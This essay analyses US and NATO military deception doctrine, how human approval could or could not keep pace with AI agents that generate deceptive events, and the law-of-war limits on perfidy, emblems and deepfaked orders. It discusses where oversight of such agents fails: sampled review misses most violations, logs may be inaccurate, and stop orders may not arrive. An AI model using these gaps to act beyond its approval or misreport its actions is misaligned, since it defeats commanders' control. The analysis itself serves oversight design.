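NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020) describes a better-framed objective, from the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition wanted Iraqi forces to stay in their defensive positions in and around Kuwait, keep the elite Republican Guard in reserve, and watch for a sea landing in the east. The Iraqis only had to keep doing what they were already doing. Marine rehearsals, dummy positions and false radio signals kept their attention on the east while some 100,000 coalition troops moved west to go around them. NATO credits the deception with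 setting the conditions for victory. But the coalition also had air superiority, and its air and artillery attacks helped hide the move by preventing the Iraqis from seeing much of it.

### Four categories of risk

The Joint Chiefs ask planners to assess the risk of each event, each series of events, and the deception as a whole. They list four general categories of risk.

The most obvious risk is that the deception fails. The target may never receive the story, may not believe it, or may believe it and be unable to act. He may also discover the deception and can then work out what it was meant to hide. The Joint Chiefs want commanders to understand this risk before they plan an operation that depends on a deception working.

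Planners may also expose their methods, even if the deception succeeds. If the Germans had discovered the double agents or the codebreaking behind Operation Bodyguard, the Allies would have lost far more than a single deception. Approvers therefore have to weigh the value of keeping a method secret against the benefit of using it now.

A third danger is that neutral or friendly forces unaware of the deception will act on it. The Joint Chiefs cite Brest in 1944, where an American deception unit simulated an armored buildup and a real American armored unit then tried to attack in the same area.

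The last category is the risk of success. The Joint Chiefs describe a small force that uses decoys to pose as a large one on a secondary line of attack, so that the enemy will spread his defenses. If he finds the threat too convincing, he may attack first, and the small force could suffer heavy losses. Planners sometimes call this "catastrophic success". The 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, the 1,100-man unit responsible for the deception at Brest, experienced something like it in another operation. A weakened German division faced the phony armor, and the German commander, who thought the Americans were about to overrun him, launched a spoiling attack to disrupt their preparations.

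The Gulf War deception carried a similar risk. By the time the real offensive began, about 20,000 coalition troops in the deception force faced some 80,000 Iraqis. The coalition troops needed the Iraqis to fear an assault enough to stay in place, but not so much that they attacked first.

Planners can reduce some risks by changing the method. The Army suggests that an electronic ruse might replace a demonstration by a combat unit, so that fewer soldiers are in danger. If the commander does not carry out the plan immediately, the deception officer has to keep the risk analysis up to date. The commander decides how much of the remaining risk to accept.

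### The deception officer and the lawyer

Each combatant command has a command military deception officer, who oversees its deception program and, through the combatant commander, sets up its procedures for reviewing and approving all three categories of deception. In the Army, corps and theater headquarters have a dedicated post for a deception officer. At divisions and below, the commander assigns the role to someone, usually the officer who coordinates information operations.

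The deception officer drafts the plan, briefs the commander, and manages the schedule once the operation begins. He does not approve the plan, but he has a lot of influence over the person who does, because the approver sees the options and risks largely as the deception staff presents them. Secrecy also limits the number of other officers who could object. Intelligence staff are a partial check, because they supply much of the evidence about how the target thinks and whether the deception is working.

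The Joint Chiefs require planners to include a military lawyer, called a judge advocate. The lawyer checks the plan against the law of war, treaties, the rules of engagement and Defense Department policy, and trains the planners in them. A plan that deliberately targets anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making needs a further legal review. The public manuals describe the lawyer as an adviser and leave approval to commanders, though a commander would presumably be reluctant to approve a plan that his own lawyer had called unlawful.

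### Changing a plan, and ending it

When a headquarters receives the order to begin an operation, it may also activate the accompanying deception plan, within the authority it already has. From then on, the staff compares the plan with events and adjusts it. Minor adjustments don't need new approval. The Army lets planners treat a change in the timing or order of individual events as minor if the deception still unfolds in basically the same way, but never a change to the goal, the objective or the commander's guidance.

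A plan that needs more than minor changes before it starts has to go back to the authority that approved it. The Army's wording is less clear about what happens after the start. The commander can then add, delete or modify scheduled events on the deception officer's recommendation, and the plan itself has to specify who may change what. Some plans have several phases and require the commander's approval before each one. A commander therefore seems to have more freedom during an operation than while preparing it, though a plan can take much of that freedom away.

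The commander can also end the deception. The termination plan identifies who has this authority, and the operations staff carries out the decision. The Joint Chiefs describe six situations for which planners should prepare:

- The deception has achieved its objective.
- The mission has changed, so the deception no longer serves a purpose.
- The risks or costs have grown, or success has become less likely.
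- The deception may still work, but too late to help the operation.
- A better opportunity has appeared, and the commander drops some events in order to redirect the rest.
- The enemy appears to have discovered some or all of it.

Planners arrange a believable end to a deception because if a fictitious division's radios all go silent on the day of the real attack, the enemy learns how the trick worked and will look for it next time. They withdraw the equipment and people under cover and may prepare a false explanation in case anyone asks questions. If the enemy discovers the deception early, the plan should provide for quickly warning the forces this endangers.

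The Joint Chiefs usually prefer never to reveal a deception, even to their own troops, except when publicity would itself hurt the enemy, for instance by making an enemy leader look foolish. The staff also has to write a report comparing the plan with what happened. Evidence about why the enemy acted as it did can take a long time to emerge, so the staff may write several interim reports before the final one.

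### How NATO differs

NATO's process has six steps instead of five, but the approver sees much the same things. For each option for the main operation, the staff prepares a "skeleton" deception plan with an objective, a target, a story and an outline of the deception. Once the commander has chosen an option, planners fully develop the deception plan for it.

NATO's approval rule is looser than the U.S. Army's, which requires approval from two echelons up. NATO says only that a joint force commander's deception may require approval from the strategic commander. It wants command of a deception to rest at the lowest level compatible with secrecy, central control and the authority to carry it out. This flexibility probably suits an alliance whose members have their own legal restrictions and do not share every secret.

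NATO also assesses risk differently, focusing mostly on gaps in planners' knowledge. It treats a deception as high-risk if planners cannot predict the target's behavior, know too little about the target's command and intelligence systems, or face an opponent with a record of detecting deceptions. American planners consider these problems too, but they treat the danger of a deception succeeding too well as a separate category of risk.

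A NATO footnote defines the decision maker whom a deception targets as "a person or artificial intelligence" with responsibility for decisions in the adversary's hierarchy. The American definition refers only to decision makers, and the joint manual's advice on analyzing them covers leadership styles, personal relationships and cultural biases. A NATO planner could therefore name an enemy AI as the target and state the objective as something the AI should do. The footnote does not address whether an AI may plan or carry out a deception.

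The United States has entered formal reservations to the NATO text. In one, it says that American personnel will use US joint doctrine to resolve differences unless NATO aligns the text with its more senior publications.

### How binding the rules are

Doctrine is less rigid than law. The Joint Chiefs call their manual authoritative but allow a commander to depart from it if he judges that exceptional circumstances require it. He could presumably combine two planning steps or leave out a worksheet without breaking any rule.

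The approval requirement is stricter than the planning steps because it rests on policy as well as doctrine. The Army says planners must follow the Chairman's instruction and those of the combatant commands. Doctrine gives a commander discretion to skip a planning step, but skipping the approval would violate policy.

The newest of the three public manuals dates from 2020. Armed forces revise such manuals from time to time, so details such as the number of echelons may have changed by 2026.

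Secrecy leaves a larger gap, because outsiders cannot read the Chairman's instruction or the joint manual's classified appendix, which covers cyberspace and deception against extremist groups, among other subjects. The public texts describe what a deception plan should contain, but not all the exceptions. In particular, they do not settle whether a senior commander may give standing approval, meaning advance approval for a whole class of deceptive acts within stated limits.

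## Can human approval keep pace with an AI that devises deceptions?

Human approval can keep pace with an AI that drafts deception plans for officers to read, but not with one that invents and carries out hundreds of deceptive acts an hour. A superior who lets a system choose the acts is approving in advance how it will behave, rather than a known list of acts, so he needs to know its limits, how it performed in tests, and how quickly someone can stop it.

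### Drafts and false documents

An AI that only drafts plans changes little about approval. Each plan still names a target, an objective and a schedule of numbered events, and a corps staff can judge these whether a major or a language model wrote them. The AI may produce more plans than a human staff would, but the U.S. Army already has its planners prepare a deception for each option they consider for the main operation, so commanders are used to discarding most of the deception plans they see.

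Reviewers can also keep up with an AI that writes false material if it doesn't write too much. Garbo's 315 letters came to roughly 630,000 words, which one officer could read in about 42 hours at 250 words a minute. Pujol and Harris wrote them over a period of years, so the reading load was light. A language model could produce as much in an afternoon, and the approver would then have to spend a week reading or approve letters that nobody on his own side had read.

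When a system discovers a deception for itself, no approver reviews it, because nobody submits a request. A commander can forbid deceptive acts outside an approved plan and require the system to log everything it sends, so that someone can find violations afterwards. The log helps only if it is accurate, and ensuring that is a separate problem.

### The arithmetic of review

Human approval has the most trouble keeping pace when people approve a deception and the AI then chooses the events. In a hypothetical plan with 20 events, staffs at two levels of command each spend 30 minutes reviewing every event. The review takes 20 × 2 × 0.5 = 20 staff hours, or a day's work for two or three officers.

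Now suppose an AI agent proposes 300 events an hour. The same review takes 300 staff hours for every hour the agent runs, so it would occupy 300 officers full time. The two reviews would also delay each event by an hour, and by then the enemy sensor it was meant for may be pointed elsewhere.

Adding reviewers would increase the risk of a leak, even if an army had them to spare. The Army limits how many people can review a deception plan because anyone who knows about the plan could give it away.

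The events must also be consistent with each other. The Army warns that a few inconsistent details can make the enemy suspicious enough to see through the whole deception. An experienced planner can probably keep a schedule of twenty events in his head. Those events form 190 pairs that might contradict each other, while three hundred events form 44,850.

### Reviewing everything, only faster

One response is to shorten the review. At one minute per event per level, 300 events take ten staff hours, so ten officers reading continuously could keep up with the agent, but their judgment would suffer.

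In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her saying that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes. This was expert testimony about targeting, not a measurement, but an officer approving one false signal a minute would be in much the same position.

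Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* summarizes an experimental study from January 2026 by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The study found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the answers and rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study a month later found that a popular chatbot's default way of talking to people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

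These studies were not about military staffs, and Defense One does not report how large the effects were or whether a deadline made them worse. But officers with one minute per event would probably not check more carefully than people who could take their time.

Deceptions are probably harder to review quickly than targets. An officer who doubts that a picture shows a tank can look at the picture again. To judge a false radio message, he has to predict how an enemy analyst will interpret it and what the enemy commander will then do. The AI can supply a fluent prediction of both, but the officer has little to check it against.

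### Sampling

A staff could instead review a random sample in full. A 5% sample of 300 events is 15 events, which takes 15 staff hours at the original pace. Suppose one event in 100 breaks a rule, so the agent commits three violations an hour. The chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. After ten hours the agent has committed 30 violations. The chance that reviewers have seen at least one is now 79%, but on average they have missed 28 or 29 of them.

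Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a persistent fault in a system, but it is poor protection against a single disastrous act, such as a false message that makes a nuclear-armed enemy think an attack on its missiles has begun. It also tends to miss contradictions, because two conflicting events are unlikely to land in the same small sample.

The agent could also carry out routine events by itself and hold any unfamiliar kind of event for a person to review, instead of having people review a random selection. Someone would then have to define "routine" in advance, which already amounts to a limited standing approval.

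### What a standing approval would have to fix

A standing approval covers a class of acts in advance, much as rules of engagement tell soldiers when they may fire. Deception doctrine already has something close to this, since the Army does not require new approval for minor changes to the timing or order of events. An AI that only rescheduled 20 approved events would arguably fall under this rule.

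A somewhat freer agent could choose from a menu of approved kinds of deception event. If the menu had 40 kinds and the staff at each of the two levels spent 30 minutes reviewing each one, the review would take 40 staff hours, however often the agent used them. Reviewers would know every kind of event the agent might use, but not the order in which the enemy would see them.

An agent that writes new events needs limits on the events themselves. The terms below mostly adapt what an American deception plan contains and add a limit on volume. In the example, a brigade wants the enemy to expect an attack on its left flank.

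| Term | Example of a limit | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target and objective | The commander of the enemy's armored reserve keeps it where it is | No. Software can check where it sends a signal, but not who will act on it |
| Story | The brigade is preparing to attack on the left | Partly. Software can flag events that contradict a written story, but it cannot be sure what the enemy will infer |
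| Conduits | Enemy radar and radio intercept only; no news outlets or public websites | Mostly. Software can block other channels, but not stop the enemy from passing a report on |
| Area | Transmitters inside a marked sector | Yes, if the system knows its own position |
| Duration | From six hours before the real attack to 36 hours after it | Yes |
| Volume | At most 30 events an hour | Yes |
| Forbidden acts | No distress calls, no offers of surrender, no protected signs | Partly. Software can block listed codes and frequencies, but the meaning of a message depends on context |
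| Power to stop | The brigade commander, the corps commander and the duty deception officer | Yes. Software can verify who sent the order |

Software is best at checking limits on place, time and channel. The most important terms, the story and the objective, depend on what an enemy officer thinks. An agent could stay inside its sector, hours and frequencies and still make the threat on the left so convincing that the enemy attacks first. An approver should therefore not conclude that the deception is going well just because the system passed all its automatic checks.

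For the same reason, people could spend their time on the enemy's reactions instead of reviewing individual events. The Army recommends carefully designed feedback at key times and does not require feedback on every item the enemy is supposed to see. This feedback can show how the enemy is reacting to several items at once, and the commander uses it to decide whether to continue, adjust or end the deception. A standing approval could require such a review every few hours and lapse if nobody carried it out.

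However, the enemy's reaction takes time to appear, because his analysts have to report what they saw and his commander has to decide how to respond. If the first reliable sign comes after six hours, an agent sending 300 events an hour will have sent 1,800 by then, while one limited to 30 an hour will have sent 180. Limiting the volume limits how much deception can go wrong before anyone has evidence of it.

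The armed forces would have to write the list of forbidden acts themselves. AI companies set rules for how customers may use their models, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that order, a military user could not rely on the vendor's rules to stop a deception that was lawful but unwise.

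### A stop order cannot recall what the enemy has seen

The Army's instructions for writing a termination plan cover how to end planned events in an orderly way, protect methods, time any release of information about the deception, and warn forces in danger. They do not cover withdrawing false material that the enemy already has.

How much this matters depends on the kind of deception. A false radar echo disappears when the transmitter stops, though the enemy may keep a record of it. Soldiers can take down a decoy. A forged order, a synthetic satellite image or a message from an invented spy stays in the files of the enemy, who can copy it and pass it to allies. The simplest way to correct it would be to tell the enemy it was false, which would reveal the deception.

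Planners can sometimes retract a report within the story. A double agent can write to his controllers that his source was mistaken and the division has moved after all. But the retraction is a new deceptive event, so it needs approval like any other, and it makes the enemy trust the agent less.

The faster an agent sends deceptive material, the more it sends before a human can stop it, and that material can't be recalled. If a duty officer needs 20 minutes to notice a problem and send the stop order, an agent sending 300 events an hour sends another 100 in that time, while one limited to 30 an hour sends ten. Under a human plan with 20 events over two days, the officer would probably stop the deception before the next event.

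A standing approval could deal with this by letting the agent send signals without further approval only if they end with the transmission. A person would approve each document, image or message before release, because such material lasts. The agent would also have to number and record each event, as American deception schedules already do, so that the staff knew which falsehoods were in circulation and whom to warn.

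The stop order might also fail to arrive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank, notes that today's drones and ground robots depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut it. A deception agent near the front would have the same weakness, and its own side's jamming might cut the link. Approval would be safer if it expired by default, so that the agent stops unless someone renews it.

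### The directive on autonomous weapons

The United States already has a policy for approving a machine's future behavior. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to such a weapon's use of force.

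Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the official responsible for research at the development stage and the official responsible for acquisition at the fielding stage.

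Several of the directive's requirements would suit a deception agent well. Testing must show that the system works against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The system must operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. The officials must review the system again if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside what they approved.

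The rule on new reviews might be hard to follow, because a deception agent could need a new review before officials had finished the last one. Methods in Ukraine go out of date within weeks, and an enemy who has seen through a trick has almost by definition changed his countermeasures.

Under the directive, officials approve a type of system for general use, whereas under deception doctrine a commander approves one plan against one enemy. A commander who gave an AI agent a standing approval would need information about both the system and the plan, because he could not judge the plan's limits without test results showing how the agent behaves within them.

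#### Does it reach deception?

The directive mostly does not cover deception by AI. It covers nonlethal and non-kinetic force, meaning force without physical impact, only when a weapon system applies it. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, such as software that plants false data in an enemy network; unarmed platforms, such as an unarmed decoy drone; and any system that isn't a weapon system, such as a language model that writes false orders.

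A jammer that chooses its own false signals is the closest case. Whether it counts as a weapon system is debatable. Even if it does, the three senior officials would not have to approve it, because the Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons from senior review when they apply nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which includes enemy radar. The jammer's makers would still have to meet the general requirements for testing and human judgment.

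The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," would not help much either. It has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. The phrase also refers to judgment over the use of force, and carrying out a feint or sending a false message is not a use of force, even though it can determine where thousands of people fight.

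#### The ordered rewrite

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. On September 16, after the deadline had passed, Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the Pentagon's policy. There was no public sign of an update by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity.

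Outside proposals for the rewrite would bring the directive closer to covering deception without clearly doing so. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which it says would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". An AI that lured an enemy column into an ambush would fit that description but not the proposed definition, because it would not have selected or engaged a target. Just Security points out that it is unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that plan and carry out multistep actions, and asks the Pentagon to clarify this.

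Congress has concentrated on lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in authority over its use (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If the American armed forces have approval rules specifically for AI-generated deception, those rules are more likely to be in restricted instructions, such as the Chairman's, than in a weapons policy.

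### Would this be ordinary delegation?

Supporters of standing approval can argue that it is nothing new. Commanders routinely tell subordinates what to achieve and leave the method to them, because a subordinate at the front sees opportunities that headquarters cannot. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), two officers writing from a Finnish perspective, make a related case for AI. They argue that hierarchical planning is too slow against an adaptive enemy, and that groups of AI agents could support tactical adjustments during combat, "provided sufficient authorization".

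They also argue that surprise opens only a brief window of opportunity, which an army keeps open by acting fast and unpredictably. In their view, Finland survived the Winter War of 1939 because its troops moved and counterattacked instead of settling into trench warfare. The same applies to deception, so an army that waited for two headquarters to approve each trick would miss many of these opportunities.

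But Liikola and Blomvall say that this way of fighting also requires acute awareness of risk and difficult military judgment. Delegating to people is fairly safe because they are capable of both. A lieutenant can see when his orders no longer make sense, and can stop or ask. He has been trained much like his commander, so he can guess what the commander would want in a case neither foresaw. He can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish him for obeying one.

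An example from Just Security shows how an approval can stop fitting the facts. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation breaks up before the drones arrive. Whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks is uncertain. A deception agent would face a similar question if the commander of the armored reserve were killed and replaced, perhaps by a bolder officer who would respond to the same threat by attacking. If the approval covered "the commander of the reserve," it would still apply on paper, but a human deception officer would probably stop and reconsider.

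The U.S. Army's rules weaken the argument from ordinary delegation. Even a brigade commander with 20 years of experience can't run a tactical deception until a headquarters two echelons up approves the plan. It would be odd to give software more authority than he has. But once the operation has started, he can usually add or change events as the enemy reacts. Supporters of AI agents have a better case when they ask for this kind of freedom within an approved plan.

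Commanders could gradually give a deception agent more freedom. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision on each target. A deception agent could start the same way, with a person approving each deception event, and gain freedom for particular kinds of event as its record improved.

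The agent could also copy one part of a subordinate's judgment by stopping to ask whenever events went beyond what its approval covered. It would ask more often the more a battle differed from its tests, and its questions would arrive when the staff had the least time to answer.

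## Which deceptions does the law of war forbid?

The law of war permits most military deception. An army may mislead the enemy about its strength, position and plans, and may even forge enemy orders. But it may not kill or wound enemy soldiers by exploiting their respect for the law, for instance by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. It also may not misuse signs such as the red cross or the white flag, even if this harms nobody. Lawyers agree on the clearest cases but disagree about capturing soldiers through such deception, using enemy uniforms, and several kinds of electronic deception.

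### The written rules

Two treaties contain the main rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit ruses of war in Article 24 and forbid certain tricks in Article 23. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines the forbidden tricks more fully. The United States has not joined the Protocol but is bound by the Hague Regulations. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) explains that the newer treaty did not replace the older one, so a state that has joined both must obey both.

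The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a list of customary rules in 2005, though governments sometimes dispute the ICRC's version. Customary rules bind even states that never signed a treaty, because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, classifies some violations of the law of war as war crimes, for which the court can imprison individuals.

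| Source | Deception it forbids | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, Article 23(b) | Treacherous killing or wounding | Death or wounding |
| Hague Regulations, Article 23(f) | Improper use of the flag of truce, the Geneva emblems, or the enemy's flag, insignia and uniform | None |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 37 | Perfidy | Death, injury or capture |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 38 | Improper use of the red cross and similar emblems; deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and other protective signs; unauthorized use of the United Nations emblem | None |
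| Additional Protocol I, Article 39 | Use of neutral flags, insignia or uniforms; use of the enemy's in attacks, or to shield, favor, protect or impede military operations | None |
| ICRC rules 58–63 | Improper use of the same signs, flags and uniforms | None |
| ICRC rule 64 | Agreeing to suspend fighting in order to surprise an enemy who relies on the agreement | None |
| ICRC rule 65 | Perfidy | Death, injury or capture |
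| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(vii) | Improper use of the flag of truce, the Geneva emblems, or the flag, insignia and uniform of the enemy or the United Nations | Death or serious injury |
| Rome Statute, Articles 8(2)(b)(xi) and 8(2)(e)(ix) | Treacherous killing or wounding, in wars between states and in civil wars | Death or wounding |

American forces follow the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which covers deception in sections 5.21 to 5.25. The Pentagon issued the manual in 2015 and updated it for the third time in July 2023. That update expanded the guidance on identifying lawful targets, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-27* (2019), a field manual shared with the Marine Corps, restates the rules on deception for troops.

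### What makes a deception perfidious

Under Article 37, perfidy betrays an adversary's confidence that the law of war either entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it. For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he raises his hands, waits until an enemy walks up to take him prisoner, and shoots his would-be captor. The CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, breaks the prohibition into four conditions.

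1. The act relates to a specific protection under the law of war. Here, nobody may attack a person who is surrendering.
2. It invites the adversary's confidence in that protection. The enemy lowers his rifle because he thinks he has to accept the surrender.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence. The soldier raised his hands in order to get a clear shot.
4. The adversary dies, or suffers injury or capture, as a result.

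The deceiver can also make the enemy believe their own people are protected. In a clear case of perfidy described in Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*, a state fakes a video of an ICRC representative inviting both sides to peace talks, then attacks the enemy's delegates on their way there.

The first condition excludes most military deception from the prohibition. A pilot who sees a dummy tank thinks it is a real tank, which he may attack. The deception does not involve legal protection, so the dummy is a ruse even if the pilot dies attacking it. The army that sets up the dummy still has to consider the danger to nearby civilians from the bombs it attracts.

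The law of war protects civilians from attack even though they wear no special emblem (Price 2020), so a soldier who dresses as a farmer to get close to an enemy and shoot him commits perfidy. If he wears the same clothes only to spy, the U.S. Army considers that the law of war does not prohibit the disguise, although the enemy may punish him as a spy under its own law.

Whether playing dead is perfidy depends on the soldier's intent. It is perfidy if he wants to lure an enemy within range and kill him, but the U.S. Army treats it as lawful if he hopes the enemy will pass by so that he can get back to his own lines. For perfidy, the Army also requires a close connection in time between the treacherous act and the killing.

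#### Harm, and the dispute over capture

The harm condition makes the prohibition much narrower than the everyday meaning of treachery. Henderson and colleagues note that Article 37 does not cover perfidious acts that only destroy property. It also doesn't cover a soldier who feigns surrender, then shoots and misses. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for punishing such attempts. This would partly restore an older rule, since the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, allowed the death penalty for "clandestine or treacherous attempts to injure an enemy".

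The treaty and the United States differ mainly on capture. Article 37 prohibits using perfidy to capture an enemy, and the ICRC regards this as customary law, which would bind the United States too. The Law of War Manual prohibits perfidy used to kill or wound, but section 5.22.2 adds that inviting the same confidence "may not be prohibited" for other purposes, such as capturing enemy personnel. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in June 2026 by West Point's Lieber Institute, lists the United States and Israel as states that dispute how much harm perfidy must cause to be prohibited.

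In 2008, Colombian forces rescued hostages from the rebel group FARC by arriving in a white helicopter with a cover story that an international humanitarian organization was running the operation. They also captured rebel leaders. Under the ICRC's view, the capture was arguably perfidious, but under the American view it was not, provided that the deception did not kill or wound anyone.

The disagreement could also divide a coalition, because the same plan might be lawful for American troops and unlawful for their allies. It probably matters more when soldiers pose as civilians to seize an enemy officer than when they fake a truce, because the U.S. Army separately forbids feigning non-hostile relations to gain a military advantage, whether or not anyone dies.

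### Why a false surrender is worse than a false tank

An enemy who suspects that a tank is a decoy can check it with other sensors or shoot at it. He cannot test a surrender by shooting, because shooting people who surrender is a war crime, so whoever feigns surrender gains an advantage from the other side's obedience to the law.

The damage continues after the attack. Troops who have lost friends to a false surrender will hesitate to accept the next one, and the people they then shoot may be surrendering honestly. The U.S. Army says such breaches of good faith endanger civilians, the wounded and others whom the law protects; make it harder to arrange surrenders or collect the dead and wounded; and can destroy the trust that both sides need to negotiate an end to the war. Watts argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one act of perfidy can permanently rule out humanitarian dealings between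 enemies.

To limit this damage, the law keeps a protection in force after a single abuse. American troops must generally still respect a white flag after isolated misuse, unless a senior authority, normally the theater commander, expressly orders otherwise. But this rule cannot make frightened soldiers trust the flag as much as they did before.

This reasoning would justify a broader prohibition than the existing one, because a false surrender that leads only to the destruction of a radar also teaches the enemy not to trust surrenders. Watts thinks modern law has narrowed the prohibition too far. Henderson and colleagues instead want lawyers to recognize perfidy as a narrow offense and keep it distinct from the other wrongs that armies commit. One of those wrongs, the misuse of protected signs, covers some of the deceptions that perfidy leaves out.

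### Misusing a protected sign

Using a protected sign for anything except its proper purpose is unlawful even if no enemy believes the sign, the user does not intend to betray anyone, and nobody is harmed. For some signs, Article 38 prohibits only deliberate misuse, so a soldier who waves a white shirt by mistake has not violated the article.

A white flag means only that the side showing it wants to communicate. It does not always mean surrender, and the enemy need not stop firing at once. An army may not use the flag to gain time for a retreat, bring up reinforcements or spy on the other side, even if it never attacks under the flag. Internationally recognized distress signals have similar protection.

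A hypothetical case from the CCDCOE shows the difference between perfidy and the misuse of protected names and emblems. A state hacks the ICRC's aid app and announces that the organization will hand out supplies beside a bridge. Thousands of civilians gather there and block enemy reinforcements from crossing, and soldiers on the far side die because help does not arrive. This is probably not perfidy, because the message won the confidence of civilians, not the enemy. It is still arguably an unlawful use of the name "Red Cross", which the First Geneva Convention protects along with the emblem. Lawyers are less certain how far the rules on emblems apply to digital imitations in general.

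The Rome Statute makes misuse of these signs a war crime only if it leads to death or serious injury. An army that misuses a red cross without hurting anyone still breaks the law of war but does not commit that crime.

### Enemy uniforms, codes and symbols on a screen

Lawyers broadly agree that soldiers may not fight in the enemy's uniform. The rule against this is separate from the ban on perfidy. Perfidy involves falsely claiming legal protection, and a soldier in enemy uniform claims none, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from attack by their enemies.

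States and experts disagree about what soldiers may do in enemy uniform before the fighting starts. Additional Protocol I forbids using the uniform to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations", which includes preparing an attack. The United States and Canada prohibit its use only during the attack itself, while some experts consider any deceptive use improper. Under the American rule, a soldier may wear an enemy uniform to gather intelligence behind enemy lines, though he risks being treated as a spy.

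Supporters of the American position can point to an American military court's 1947 acquittal of Otto Skorzeny, whose German commandos wore American uniforms during the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944. The Case Matrix Network, which collects material on war crimes law, cites commentators who reject the acquittal as a guide, partly because the published analysis of it ignored the drafting history of the Hague rule.

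The U.S. Army allows its troops to use the enemy's codes and passwords because it expects any army to guard against this. It interprets the ban on using enemy insignia as covering only "concrete visual objects".

Computer screens make that distinction harder to apply. In another CCDCOE case, a state hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two armies. Enemy pilots sent to bomb the hacking state's forces see their own side's symbol over the target and call off the strike. This isn't perfidy either, because the law of war gives soldiers no protection against fire from their own side. Whether the hackers misused the enemy's emblems depends on whether a symbol on a screen counts as an emblem.

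The ban on using enemy emblems can be read broadly to cover electronic identification, because emblems exist to tell the two sides apart and pilots now rely on screens for that. A narrower reading limits the ban to physical objects such as flags and uniforms. This reading fits the treaty's wording better, and hacking a database is more like stealing a password than wearing an enemy uniform. But the case for the broader reading would be stronger if armies came to identify each other mostly by electronic means.

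### Deepfaked commanders

American doctrine has long accepted forged orders. The Army's 1956 law-of-war manual, as reproduced in Psywarrior's *Deception and Disinformation*, listed "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander" among legitimate ruses. The 2019 manual uses broader terms, such as bogus messages and dispatches. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by legal experts on how the law applies to cyber operations, also treats bogus orders as ruses. Deepfakes make forged orders more convincing, but their legality still depends on what they lead the enemy to believe.

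Suppose a fake video shows an enemy general ordering his troops out of a strategically important city. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this is most likely a lawful ruse. The soldiers leave because they think they have an order, not because they think the law protects them on the road, so the deception remains a ruse even if the deceiver ambushes them there.

Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, disagrees. He argues that a fake order that moves troops into a compromised position could amount to perfidy if it leads to their death or capture. This seems to overlook the requirement that the deceived troops rely on a legal protection. Akkuş applies that requirement to another example, where one army uses false media reports to lure 500 enemy soldiers into a village and kills them. He concludes that the reports were probably a ruse, because the soldiers did not enter the village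 relying on any such protection.

A stronger objection concerns the general's uniform. If images on a screen count as enemy emblems, a state that has joined Additional Protocol I might violate Article 39 by showing the uniform to help its own operation. A forged voice message would avoid this problem.

A deceiver might also use the fake general to order enemy troops to lay down their arms, much as the fake video of President Zelensky did. If he takes them prisoner and treats them properly, they receive the protection they expected, so he has not betrayed their confidence. The U.S. Army accepts the similar trick of inducing a surrender by falsely claiming superior strength. If the deceiver instead shoots the soldiers as they come out with their hands up, he is unlawfully attacking people who have surrendered, whatever led them to do so. It is probably also perfidy if he planned the shooting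 from the start.

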